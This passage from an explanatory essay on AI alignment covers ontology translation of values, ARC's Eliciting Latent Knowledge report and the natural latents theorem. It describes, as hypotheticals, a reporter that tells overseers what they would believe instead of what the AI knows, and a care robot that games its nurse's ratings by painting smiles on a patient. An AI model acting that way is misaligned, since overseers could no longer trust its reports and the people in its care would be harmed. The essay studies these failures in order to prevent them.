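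He proposes to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. Let U be the utility function on the old states. For each new state, let φ give the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The utility of a new state is the average of U under those probabilities. To find φ, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible.

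He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, and matched the new middle cell with each of the two old inner cells at a probability of about one half.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
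|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility, if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row shows the goal of De Blanc's agent, and the answer there is the one most people would give. The bottom row applies his φ to a different goal, and the agent gets half a point for standing in the middle of the corridor. It isn't clear that anyone who set that goal would have wanted this. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

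A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposes defining an agent's values on a deliberately loose model from the start, so that the values always apply even if the agent's theory of the world changes. The agent then considers only detailed theories that come with a translation into the loose model. The designer has to choose a loose model that every good theory will fit. People who believe in ghosts, for example, may not have started with such a model.

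### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI with a better model of the world than ours could perhaps tell us what we want to know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and people choose a plan by looking at the predicted video. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The predicted video would still look fine, even though the AI may have represented the theft internally in order to predict it.

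The report considers training a second program, a *reporter*, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they believe they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- a *direct translator*, which works out what the AI's model implies about the diamond and puts it into words;
- a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that.

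The translator and the simulator give the same answers as long as people judge the training cases correctly. They disagree about the photograph, which is the kind of case people needed a reporter for. If Ruth's nurse asked them about the painted smile, the translator would put the chance that Ruth is happy at 0.5, and the simulator would put it at 0.95.

Nothing in the training data favours the translator, so the report looks for other reasons training might produce it. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person seems like a lot of work. But if the AI's model is very unlike ours, translating it may be even more work. The report considers several such ideas and describes how each might still produce a simulator. These are possibilities, not predictions, and a particular network may well have a simple representation of the diamond that is easy to read. The reward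 that Everitt and colleagues calculate from an agent's beliefs also needs a translator.

### Natural latents

Translation would be easier if different models had to share some of their variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that under certain conditions they must. The paper considers two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that helps explain them. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

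- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either part is enough on its own to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose a factory makes each pair of gloves either red or blue, and each glove picks up its own random scratches. X₁ is the left glove and X₂ is the right one. The pair's colour is a natural latent because anyone can see it on either glove, and once they know it, the scratches on one glove don't help them predict the other.

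Alice explains the matching gloves by their colour. Bob has never thought about colour as such, and explains them by which of four vats the pair was dyed in. (Two of the vats hold red dye and two hold blue.) His variable also satisfies mediation, and he and Alice assign the same probabilities to every combination of gloves. Bob's variable must then determine Alice's:

1. Take any one of Bob's vats. By mediation, the two gloves from that vat vary independently.
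2. Alice can read her variable off either glove, and always gets the same answer from both.
3. Two things that vary independently can't always agree unless neither of them varies.
4. So all the gloves from that vat have the same value of Alice's variable, and Bob can translate each vat into a colour.

The argument works for any variable that makes the gloves independent, not just for vats. Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice has this guarantee *only* if her variable is natural. Bob might use the entire left glove as his variable, because once it is fixed, it can't vary with the right one. If Alice's variable has to follow even from that, it must be readable from the left glove, and by the same reasoning from the right.

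Alice can therefore value red gloves and be sure that Bob's model will contain what she values. Bob can't be similarly sure if he values gloves from the second vat, because nothing about a glove shows which vat it came from.

Few variables meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand and notes whether each batch has more heads or tails. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches will give the same answer. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the other's answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias is then uncertain about the answer by at most about 0.12 bits.

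The problem facing De Blanc's agent may also be smaller than it seemed. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because anyone can estimate it precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. If a new theory makes the same predictions about two such chunks and fully explains why they are correlated, the temperature can be calculated from the new theory's variables, whether or not they include atoms.

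### What the theorem leaves open

Many things that people value may not be natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. A pupil's knowledge of chemistry affects her answers to two exam questions, but neither answer reveals how much she knows. Each half of a long exam would come closer to revealing it, just as five hundred rolls of a die reveal its bias much better than one. It is less clear what would correspond to the two halves for Ruth's happiness. Her face and voice are evidence of it, but neither is conclusive.

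The guarantee also covers only models that assign the same probabilities to what they explain. Two people who agree about how happy people look and sound may disagree completely about painted faces, and an agent can bring about situations that neither of them has considered. If somebody re-dyes the left glove, "the colour of the pair" stops meaning anything. The theorem is about translating between two models, and does not establish whether the translation is robust when an agent optimises for the result.

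It also shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. In the vault example, a direct translator might exist, but training might still produce the human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic representation hypothesis as part of their support for the hope that different minds share concepts, but the evidence for that hypothesis is mixed. Their paper proves theorems and works through examples, but doesn't test whether the variables inside trained networks satisfy the conditions.

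People who discussed the pointers problem online raised a different objection, that finding what a value refers to is not the same as training a system to pursue it. Suppose engineers know exactly which pattern in the care robot's network represents Ruth's happiness. If they train the robot on the nurse's ratings, a robot that wants high ratings will still do as well as one that wants Ruth to be happy, at least until one of them finds the paint. Some also concluded that engineers should study how training produces values instead of trying to define the right ones, since people learn to care about each other without a definition of happiness.

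The engineers could instead connect the pattern directly to the robot's planning, so that the robot chooses whichever action its model predicts will make Ruth happiest. This is the repair from the beginning, but with the right variable, and it would stop the robot from painting smiles to impress the nurse. But the robot, like any planner, would tend to choose actions that its model overrates. And if the robot goes on learning, it may come to represent Ruth's happiness differently, and the engineers would have to find the new pattern.
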